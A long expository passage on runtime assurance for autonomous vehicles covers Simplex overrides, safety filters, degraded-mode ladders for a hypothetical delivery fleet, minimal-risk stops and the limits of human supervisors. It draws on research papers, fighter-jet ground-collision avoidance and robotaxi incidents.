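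*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of filters. A filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the smallest correction, and for some kinds of vehicle it is hard to guarantee a solution in time. It also checks only the present moment, so it can let the system reach a state in which no available command satisfies the condition. Finding a valid h for a complicated vehicle with limited braking and steering is an open problem.

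Another alternative is to gradually blend the two controllers' commands as the system nears the edge of the safe region. But if the capable controller steers left around an obstacle and the simple one steers right, an equal blend sends the system straight into it.

### Recomputing the safe region for current conditions

A filter that assumes 4 m/s² of braking fails on a slippery road, just as a Simplex override does. The company could always assume 2 m/s², but then its vehicles could never exceed 8 m/s where a person might appear, and a trip they would otherwise drive at full speed would take 25% longer.

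Jäger and colleagues avoid this kind of worst-case assumption by recomputing the recoverable region as conditions change. They tested the method on a small robot that had a top speed of 1.5 m/s and had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. Beforehand, they computed a separate recoverable region for each narrow range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller setting on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimated how sharply the path ahead bent and combined only the regions for the bends it was about to meet. The combined region is at least as large as one that must work for every possible bend, so the override can act less often. The robot also had a slower version of the simple controller, which could recover from more states, and a faster version, which could often return it to its path sooner.

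In 4,000 simulated runs, the team reversed the capable controller's steering for three seconds. A monitor that looked one step (0.05 s) ahead kept the robot within its 1 m limit every time. But the simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation, and those equations left out effects such as wheel slip.

With a one-step look-ahead, the real robot's largest deviation ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the controller and the curve. A 0.5 s look-ahead still produced three small violations. Only a 0.75 s look-ahead was safe in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m. The team found the 0.75 s value by testing, so the mathematical proof doesn't cover it.

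The robot then made three runs on an urban track, controlled by a neural network trained on recorded human driving. Apart from the start and end of each run, the override acted an average of once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The monitor's calculations were fast enough for the 50 ms control cycle, taking an average of 0.03 ms and at most 4.1 ms per cycle in the earlier tests on circular tracks.

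The delivery company could apply the same idea to friction. If a vehicle estimates that friction is between 0.3 and 0.5, it should plan for 0.3. It can then brake at only 2.9 m/s² and needs 22 m to stop from full speed, so it should slow to about 9.4 m/s. Friction is harder to estimate than curvature, though, because a robot can calculate curvature from its planned path but may not discover ice until it brakes. The method also can only combine regions that engineers have computed in advance, so it has no region for a kind of change they left out.

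### Combining learned and verified perception

An override also needs the positions of obstacles. An earlier design called Perception Simplex finds them with a laser scanner and a geometric method that engineers can analyse. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m, for example, the guarantee would cover obstacles at least 0.45 m tall at 17.5 m, but only those at least 0.7 m tall at 30 m. On a slippery road, the vehicle has to detect obstacles from further away, where the guarantee no longer covers the lower ones.

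This method can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the vehicle may brake for one it would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) lets the verified part use lane markings detected by the learned part, which safety standards normally forbid. An obstacle in the vehicle's own lane still triggers emergency braking, but one in the next lane only makes the vehicle ease off the accelerator.

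The team tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design. When the learned part missed an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle crashed in every run without an override and in none with the old or new design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the vehicle never crashed under any design, but the old design completed only 10% of its routes because it kept making emergency stops, while the new one completed 70%.

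Before it brakes, the verified part can also send the planner the obstacle's location and give it a chance to find another route. In a separate simulator, a vehicle using this method completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its own lane. The team has not tested communication in both directions in one vehicle.

The safety proof assumes that the sensors work, obstacles stand still and lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues reasonably point out that a vehicle needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway. But their own formulas show what cooperation costs when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes harm, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the override. The total risk is f₁ with the old design and

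f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

with the new one. If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, cooperation raises the risk from 20% to 56%, compared with 92% for a vehicle with no override. Both designs offer guarantees only when obstacle detection fails alone. Unforeseen changes often won't respect that condition, because low sun on a wet road can hide the lane markings and a pedestrian at the same time.

### Checking that the trip can still be finished

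An action can be safe for the next few seconds and still lead to trouble later. A delivery vehicle with a low battery might turn into a long street that is clear of traffic but has no legal place to park within its remaining range. A monitor that checks only for collisions would allow the turn.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check on the whole trip. The vehicle must pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. Before the vehicle carries out each command, a monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if any step would be unsafe or make the trip impossible to finish.

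They tested the new monitor in a highway simulator by introducing faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Over 108 runs per method, 44% succeeded with no runtime assurance and 73% succeeded with the monitor. A conventional Simplex override also had a 44% success rate and detected none of the planning faults, because they posed no immediate danger. In runs without faults, the new monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

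The fallback had activated in all 30 runs that still failed. Twenty-four of them involved a platform safety failure, the category that includes collisions, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The fallback only slowed the vehicle and kept it in its lane. Better prediction would not fix most of these failures, so the company should test its simple fallback controller on crowded streets before improving its monitor.

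### Why approving proposals one at a time can fail

Some monitors test each proposed action statistically and accept a small error rate. Wan and colleagues show why this common practice can fail when the planner is allowed to try again. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe action, and a planner submits ten unsafe actions in turn, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

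After 50 attempts, the risk is 92%. This can happen without any attempt to defeat the monitor, because many planners normally retry after a rejection. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the errors always occurred together, retrying would add no risk, but with no assumption about how they are related, the risk after ten attempts could be as high as 50%.

If the planner can keep proposing actions until the monitor accepts one, each retry adds a chance that an unsafe action gets through, even if the monitor can observe everything relevant. To prevent this, the monitor can first work out the whole set of actions it judges safe, with a limit on the chance that the set contains any unsafe one, and let the planner choose freely from it. For a delivery vehicle, the monitor could calculate the least braking that is safe on the present road and accept anything at or above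 it. More proposals would then add no risk. Bansal and colleagues also let the planner try again, but their check uses fixed rules. If the assumptions behind those rules hold, they approve only safe actions, so retrying adds no risk there either.

A separate theorem in the same work concerns monitors that observe only part of the state. Suppose two road conditions look similar, but full speed is safe on only one of them. Let a be the chance that the monitor permits full speed on the dangerous road, r the chance that it refuses full speed on the safe one, and δ the total variation distance between what the sensors report in the two cases. Then

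a + r + δ ≥ 1

For a camera used to distinguish black ice from wet asphalt, δ might be 0.1. A monitor that permits full speed on ice at most 1% of the time must then refuse full speed on at least 89% of harmless wet roads. Adding a road temperature sensor would increase δ. Without one, the company could permit only speeds that are safe on both surfaces, or keep the vehicles off the road on nights when ice is possible.

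Wan and colleagues' results are mathematical, and they ran no experiments. The calculation about retrying is simple enough to be convincing without them, but it is unclear how often this mistake occurs in real monitors.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft provide unusually good field evidence for automatic overrides. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to keep pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

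The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. When the two touch, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The system saved a trainee who had lost consciousness during a high-g manoeuvre. NASA, which helped develop it, explains that it warns the pilot first, locks the pilot's controls during the recovery, and hands them back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

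The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but this is an expected capability, not a measured rate.

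The US armed forces are extending their use of automatic ground collision avoidance. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version. The Navy's F/A-18s have had a system that only warns the pilot, which cannot help a pilot who is unconscious. The Navy now plans to make the recovery automatic, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports an admission that the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes.

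The individual saves are persuasive, because an aircraft diving towards the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But the totals leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and activations that were not needed. The capable, unverified controller in this case is a human pilot, so the record supports the switching arrangement but includes no test of it with learned software.

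Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground is also easier than driving in a city. The ground doesn't move, and engineers can map it in advance. Pulling up usually takes the aircraft into empty sky, whereas a delivery vehicle has no manoeuvre that is safe as often.

### What an override costs

Pilots at first resisted Auto GCAS because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to the Service to America Medals programme, which honours US government employees. The first save, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds. The Air Force had required the design to avoid needless activations, and Air Combat Command says the system activates only when necessary to prevent a collision. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), an evaluation of a NASA version for light aircraft, likewise measured both protection and nuisance.

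On the road, a needless emergency stop can be dangerous because a vehicle behind may not stop in time. A monitor that checks only the straight line ahead could easily cause one on a bend, where a car parked on the outside may be less than 17.5 m straight ahead of a delivery vehicle that is about to turn. A monitor that checks the planned path wouldn't brake for the parked car, but it would rely on the capable controller to steer as planned, and might brake too late if the controller didn't.

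Rapid switching, or chattering, occurs at the edge of the recoverable region. The override brakes until the vehicle is just inside the region, then returns control to the driving software, which speeds up and triggers the override again. This makes the movement jerky and wears the brakes. Switching can even make a system unstable when each controller would be stable by itself. The usual remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside the region. During a recovery, they allow switches only to a simple controller that recovers faster, which limits the number of switches.

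An override that shares sensors with the driving software is a less independent check on it. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and one miss in ten comes from a shared cause such as a dirty lens, both will miss the same pedestrian about 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The delivery company should give the override its own radar, even if the radar is less accurate than the camera in good conditions.

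Some hazards have no simple safe response. The 17.5 m calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a cyclist is riding towards the vehicle at 5 m/s, the cyclist covers another 15 m in the 3 s the vehicle needs to stop. To stop before they meet, the vehicle must detect the cyclist at least 32.5 m away, but it may not do so until they are 20 m apart. To be sure of stopping in time, it would have to drive at no more than about 6.7 m/s on any street where this could happen, and the cyclist could still ride into it after it stopped. In practice, the company has to assume that most cyclists will brake or steer, and it should state that assumption in the register.

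Stopping can also be the wrong response, as it was for the cars that blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut. The company can partly solve this by counting "stopped in a junction" as a harmful state. The monitor would then let a vehicle enter only if the simple controller could stop before the junction or continue to a clear space on the far side. The simple controller would need to steer and cross traffic as well as brake, making it much harder to verify.

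## Designing the degraded modes and the way back to normal

A delivery vehicle needs several degraded modes between normal driving and an emergency stop. For each mode, the company has to decide when a vehicle enters it, what the vehicle can no longer do, how long it may stay in that mode, and what must be true before it leaves the mode.

### The delivery fleet's ladder of modes

The company uses six modes, ordered roughly by how much the vehicle can still do.

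| Mode | Enter when | Functions lost | Longest stay | Return when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every monitor is clear | None | The 10-hour day | Not applicable |
| Slow, with wider margins | A monitor raises an alarm, or grip is too low for 10 m/s | Speeds above 5 m/s | 30 minutes | 10 s pass without another alarm; if two monitors agreed, three independent checks are clear |
| Restricted routes | Slow mode runs out, or the company marks an area as flooded or without power | Speeds above 5 m/s, the marked area, and streets with no kerb space | 2 hours | The operations manager lifts the restriction and the checks for slow mode are clear |
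| Advice needed | The vehicle can't find a safe way on, but the radio link works | Passing that point unaided | 30 s, waiting short of the junction | An assistant answers and the vehicle's own checks allow the move |
| Pull over | No answer comes within 30 s, the radio link or a brake circuit fails, many signals are dark, or a sensor needs cleaning | The rest of the trip | 2 minutes of driving, then parked | The cause has gone, a self-test passes and a person confirms |
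| Stop in place | The vehicle has touched someone or something, can't steer, or has no safe path to the kerb | All movement | 15 minutes until someone arrives | A person has looked around and underneath the vehicle |

Slowing down is a good first response to almost any alarm, even if the vehicle can't identify the cause. At 5 m/s the simple braking controller needs 5.6 m to stop, compared with 17.5 m at full speed. A vehicle in slow mode could lose half its 20 m detection range and still stop in time.

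A vehicle can skip modes as its capabilities decline. If the radio link fails, it can't ask for advice, so it pulls over immediately. The vehicle must also be able to leave each mode without relying on whatever has just failed. While waiting for advice, it runs its own 30-second timer so that a long queue of requests can't keep it in the road.

The time limits are there because risk builds up over time. Suppose that one of a vehicle's two brake circuits fails, and that the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If the vehicle drives for two minutes to reach the kerb, the chance of losing its brakes altogether is about 1 in 300,000. If it instead kept driving for the last five hours of its day, the chance would be 1 in 2,000. The 15-minute limit on stop in place is instead a target for the company's staff, because the vehicle has no safer mode to move to.

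### Why returning takes more evidence than slowing down

Suppose driving at full speed in dangerous conditions does 200 times as much harm as driving slowly when nothing is wrong. The vehicle should be in slow mode whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.5%. The same limit applies to entering and leaving slow mode, but just after an alarm the chance of danger is well above it.

With the monitors described earlier, a single camera alarm has a 0.94% chance of being real, which is enough to slow the vehicle down. An independent clear check is 20 times as likely in good conditions as in bad ones, so one clear check reduces the chance to about 0.05% and the vehicle can soon speed up again. If the camera and the radar both raise an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is about 90%. The first clear check then reduces it to 31%, the second to 2.2% and the third to 0.11%, so the vehicle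 needs three clear checks to return to full speed.

The checks have to be independent, so three camera frames from the same street don't count as three checks. Slow driving can also hide the problem. At 5 m/s a vehicle needs a friction coefficient of only 0.07, so ten minutes without a skid is little evidence that it could stop from 10 m/s. The override assumes braking at 4 m/s², so the vehicle should achieve that in a test stop from 5 m/s, which takes about 3 m, when nobody is close behind.

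*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who reported spending an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over more than ten times during the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026. Each time, the car may have correctly judged that it could get past the water in front of it. But pulling over every nine minutes is good evidence that the next street will be flooded too. The delivery company could add a rule that ends the trip after a third pull-over within 30 minutes and keeps the vehicle parked until the operations manager reopens the area.

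The whole fleet may also try to return to normal mode at once. If an assistant has to confirm each return and each confirmation takes a minute, five assistants need 40 minutes to release 200 vehicles. The company should release perhaps ten vehicles first and check that they stay in normal mode before releasing the rest, because a mistaken all-clear would otherwise send the whole fleet back into the same trouble.

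### Systems that cannot simply stop

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping or shutting down, and fail-operational if it must keep working. An airliner over an ocean may be three hours from a runway, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational. A robot arm holding a heavy load would drop it if the power were cut, so designers fit brakes that springs close when the power fails. The arm can then stop safely, unless it has pinned somebody and needs to move to release them.

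Fail-operational systems need backup components that take over when the main ones fail. But a single cause can disable both, just as it can disable both the driving software and an override that uses the same sensors. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, draw the same lesson from nuclear power stations, where extra copies of a safety system were not enough and engineers needed different designs, such as different types of backup diesel generator.

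A delivery vehicle falls between these cases. It can stop, but first it has to steer and brake for up to two minutes, so its steering, brakes and some of its sensors must be fail-operational for that long.

### Minimal risk conditions in the standards

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, describes the purpose of a minimal risk condition as reducing the risk of a crash. At level 3 of the standard's automation scale, a person in the car must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. J3016 allows anything from a halt in the current lane to a drive back to the depot, so a car blocking a junction can meet the definition.

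UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems, is more specific about how a car gets there:

1. The system asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds.
2. If there is still no response, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may begin at once.
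3. The car comes to a standstill unless the driver takes over first. It may not move off again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

A separate emergency manoeuvre, for imminent collisions, allows braking harder than 5 m/s².

The regulation first limited these systems to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops after about 14 seconds and 200 m. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which stopping this way takes about 19 seconds and 520 m. The car may then be standing in a motorway lane. Kröger and Brettin note that engineers usually don't consider such a stop safe, because the traffic behind the car is moving so much faster. A vehicle that hits it at 130 km/h has 13 times the kinetic energy it would have at 36 km/h, the delivery fleet's top speed.

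### How safe it is to stop

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at around 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping with her still underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

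Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but in this case it was far more dangerous. The Cruise car had already stopped, and it moved again although its system had not identified what was under it. The delivery fleet's ladder therefore requires a vehicle to stop in place after any contact, however minor it seems, and to stay there until a person has looked underneath.

More often, stopping causes harm by blocking other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. After a fatal shooting there in 2026, a driverless car obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered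 it away by hand. The case closest to the delivery fleet is a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine in 2025.

Tandon and colleagues argue that vehicles need to recognise people in authority and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. This would have helped in Austin if the car could still drive, but it would help less when a vehicle has lost its steering or power. We can't tell from the review how often stopping makes matters worse, because it draws on news reports and official hearings and doesn't count the stops that went well. Some of its entries don't involve stopping, such as one about a car that drove at night without headlights. It also lists the Cruise crash as a stopping incident, although the dragging happened because the car moved off again.

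A stopped state may also become unstable, as it did for the Waymo cars that ran out of power in the Presidio on 4 July 2026. Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that Waymo's few dozen remote assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once even with communications. A car with an empty battery is a bigger problem than one that is waiting, because nobody can drive it away even after the road clears.

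The delivery company can prevent some of this by accounting for energy when it sets its time limits. Suppose a vehicle keeps 1 kWh in reserve and its computers and sensors use 500 W, so it can stand for two hours before it loses power. If it parks and switches off everything except its lights, brakes and radio, and these use 100 W, the reserve lasts ten hours. A vehicle stuck in a jam can't switch off its sensors, so it should leave the jam for a kerb space while it still has the energy to reach one.

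The case for stopping is strong. Tandon and colleagues accept that it reduces the immediate risk of a crash. A stationary vehicle can't run anyone over, and stopping gives it time to gather information or get help. Floods show the danger of driving on. During the November storm, San Francisco's fire department rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater. In May, after its flood recall, Waymo had halted service in four cities because of severe weather, and service in San Antonio was already paused. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that one empty car had driven onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck.

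Stopping is often right for the first few seconds, but its safety depends on where the vehicle stops and for how long. Designers who count only collisions will miss most of the harm described in the review, because a vehicle's crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances.

### Reducing the fleet before the vehicles get stuck

At about 10:20 AM on 18 November, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street. It blocked one of the only passable lanes, which a witness said was the shallowest. The passenger whose car kept pulling over could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling. Waymo suspended its service around 11 AM. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and already cut the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

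Reducing the fleet is a degraded mode for the whole delivery company, which can estimate how many vehicles to keep running. If all 200 vehicles pulled over every nine minutes, like the passenger's car, and asked for help each time, they would make about 22 requests a minute. Five assistants can answer only five a minute, so at most 45 vehicles could operate. The real limit is lower, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue grows quickly when the assistants have no spare time. A fleet of 30 would keep them busy about two-thirds of the time.

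The company has to make this reduction before the streets flood, since a vehicle already surrounded by water can't drive back to the depot. Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storm, from 4 AM on 23 November, citing forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. A pause like this is the safest option for the streets, but it removes the service completely and depends on a good forecast, and no forecast would have warned of the December 2025 power cut.

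### Staying put or moving on

Kröger and Brettin examined what should happen after a private automated car has reached a minimal risk condition, a stage that earlier researchers had mostly ignored. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave that condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, a standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires a person to be involved in resuming the trip. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault remains or one that has only partly recovered.

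Researchers listed nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, in three groups: faults, reaching the edge of the operational design domain, and events the designers had not considered. In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they used a series of yes-or-no questions to work out what could follow from five of these reasons. The car could safely reach a minimal risk condition in most cases, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many sequences ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective.

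The remote operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it limp to a better place. Moving it has its own risks. The connection may drop halfway, a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. The operator also has to judge these risks mainly from data sent by the failed car.

Suppose a delivery vehicle with a damaged sensor has stopped in a traffic lane. Letting it creep to the kerb carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, and leaving it in the lane carries a 1 in 100,000 chance for each minute it stays. The two risks are equal after 10 minutes, so the vehicle should stay if staff can arrive in 5 minutes. If they need 15, it should move at once, because waiting first would add to the total risk.

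Now suppose the company accepts a risk of no more than 1 in 20,000 for any single recovery. With help 15 minutes away, both staying and moving exceed this limit. Kröger and Brettin recognise that operators may have to choose between two unacceptable options, and that this could create legal problems. The operator can still choose the smaller risk, but the company can't call that risk acceptable just because nothing better was available.

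It is better to prevent the situation. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping vehicles off roads where a stop would be unacceptable, even if they can drive there well. Another option is to let a vehicle go a little further before it stops. The delivery company can turn these suggestions into a rule for its maps. A vehicle that is pulling over has two minutes at up to 5 m/s, so it can cover at most 600 m. No permitted route should have a stretch of more than 600 m without a safe place to stop, and the company should allow for spaces that other vehicles have taken. Kröger and Brettin studied only private cars, but they note that a road's shoulder may not have room for several vehicles of one fleet.

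Their analysis gives no probabilities, and they call their ranking of the options by risk illustrative. The analysis is most useful as a list of questions that a company should answer before release. The company would have to estimate the probabilities from its own records, such as records of how often a faulty vehicle hit something while pulling over to the kerb.

### The dependability cage

*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes how Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) built and tested a way for a vehicle and a remote operator to share these decisions. Their "dependability cage" is a runtime monitor on board the vehicle, connected to a control centre. They developed it for parcel delivery in Germany, where a van would drive itself between stops while a postal worker delivered on foot.

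The van has four modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. The cage uses a laser scanner to detect obstacles in a zone around the van that changes with the van's speed and steering. It also measures how sharp the camera image is. If something enters the zone or the image becomes too blurred, the cage triggers an emergency stop and alerts the operator.

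The next step depends on the cause. If a rubbish bin has narrowed the road, the operator can switch the van to limited mode, in which it drives past slowly with a smaller safety distance while the operator watches. The van then requests full autonomy, but only the operator can restore it, after confirming that the problem is over. If a person is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits for them to leave. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the postal worker to remove them and then checks the image.

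The cage's limited mode accepts a smaller distance to obstacles, whereas the delivery fleet's slow mode increases the spare distance. A smaller distance can be reasonable at low speed, since a vehicle needs less than a third as much distance to stop from 5 m/s as from 10 m/s. But safety in limited mode also depends on the operator noticing trouble on a video feed and reacting in time.

Aniculaesei and colleagues first tested the system on a one-eighth scale model car in a laboratory, then on a full-sized electric vehicle on a test track in Brunswick. On the track, they drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s and put a translucent bag over the camera. The cage detected both problems and requested an emergency stop. They had to adjust the cage for the larger vehicle because sunlight and additional laser scanners produced false points in the data.

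The tests show that the modes and handovers can work, but the team reported no error rates or reaction times. One result is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the cage requested the stop 1 m before impact, but stopping within 1 m from even 5 m/s would require braking at 12.5 m/s², almost twice what dry asphalt normally allows. The team may have meant that the vehicle would stop 1 m short of the object, but the paper gives no stopping distances to confirm this.

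The logic that switches between modes is simple enough for engineers to verify by model checking, but the proof assumes negligible delays between the sensors, the vehicle and the control centre. A delivery vehicle at full speed travels 5 m during a half-second delay, so the company would have to include delays in the model or have the vehicle make every urgent decision on board.

The delivery company could adopt the rule that a person confirms the return to full autonomy, but the cage's method of stopping first would work badly for a large fleet. An emergency stop leaves a van wherever it is until an operator responds, and a power cut or a flood could stop many vans within minutes. Aniculaesei and colleagues plan to let the van steer around obstacles under supervision without stopping first. When sensors get dirty or connections are lost, the delivery fleet's vehicles should park themselves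 before an operator has to respond. They can then wait at the kerb for the 40 minutes that five assistants might need to release the whole fleet.

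## Handing the problem to a human supervisor

The delivery fleet's ladder of modes requires a person to advise a vehicle that can't find a way forward, release one that has parked, or look underneath one that has hit something. How much a person can help depends on what they already know about the situation and how long the vehicle can safely wait while they learn the rest.

### Four roles for a supervisor

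A constant watcher monitors the system and intervenes when they notice trouble, like the safety driver in a test car. A standby driver may do other things but must take over when the system signals. An adviser on request attends to a vehicle only when it sends a question, then answers and moves on to another vehicle. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle over a radio link.

For a delivery vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the roles would make these demands:

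| Role | What the person must know | How quickly they must act |
|---|---|---|
| Constant watcher | What is around the vehicle and what it is about to do | In about 1 s, if a person steps out 20 m ahead on dry asphalt |
| Standby driver | The same, learned from scratch, and why the system gave up | In about 10 s, while the system keeps driving |
| Adviser on request | The answer to one question, and enough of the scene to judge it | Within 30 s, while the vehicle waits |
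| Remote driver | Everything a driver would see, and how old the picture is | Continuously, with delays of no more than a few tenths of a second |

The delivery company's assistants and Waymo's are both advisers on request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle. Advising on request is the only one of the four roles that lets a few people serve a large fleet, because assistants spend no time on vehicles that are doing well.

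Constant watching needs far more people. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, had 24 people each watch between three and nine simulated vehicles in a model of suburban Coventry. The participants only had to spot vehicles that might need help, and a separate operator dealt with those vehicles. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for interventions the vehicles didn't need. If each person watched seven vehicles, the delivery company would need 29 people just to watch its fleet.

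Even that may be optimistic. In a related study, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, each vehicle produced an event that might call for intervention about once every 10 minutes, so a person watching seven vehicles would see one every minute and a half. On an ordinary day, a delivery vehicle needs help about once every two hours. A person watching seven of them would wait an average of 17 minutes between events and would find it much harder to stay alert.

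### How long a takeover takes

The evidence on standby drivers comes mostly from driving simulators. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. In conditions where the average was longer, takeover times also varied more, so the slowest drivers were further behind the average.

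For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The median time was 4.6 seconds when the drivers had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but one driver took 25.7 seconds. The drivers were under no time pressure, so some could have been quicker in an emergency.

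A designer has to plan for the slow drivers. Suppose half of all takeovers happen within 4.5 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution (one with a long tail of slow responses) whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6. Then 5% of takeovers will last longer than

4.5 × e^(1.645 × 0.6) ≈ 12 s

A vehicle at 10 m/s travels 45 m during the median takeover time of 4.5 seconds, and about 120 m in 12 seconds. About 9% of drivers would still not have taken over after 10 seconds, the time UN Regulation 157 normally gives them before the car starts to stop by itself.

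Touching the controls only starts a takeover. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A standby driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds counts as fast in most of these studies, but may drive badly for the next half-minute, while the difficult situation has to be dealt with.

### Why supervising makes people less ready

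In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator rarely practises the job but has to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than routine operation. Operators also need to know what the system has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that staff in process plants came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, which a driver given 10 seconds to take over can't do.

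Bainbridge cited earlier experiments showing that people can't effectively watch a screen for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a personal phone had distracted the driver throughout the trip, and that Uber had done too little to guard against the complacency that automation encourages.

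Later studies have tested how much skill people lose. Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hands-on flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. If this applies to other systems, supervisors will need to practise more than steering, because the main skill they lose is working out what is going on.

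*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, found a similar effect at four Polish medical centres. Before the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without the software. The study was observational, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. But if the software caused it, very experienced doctors lost some of their skill within a few months.

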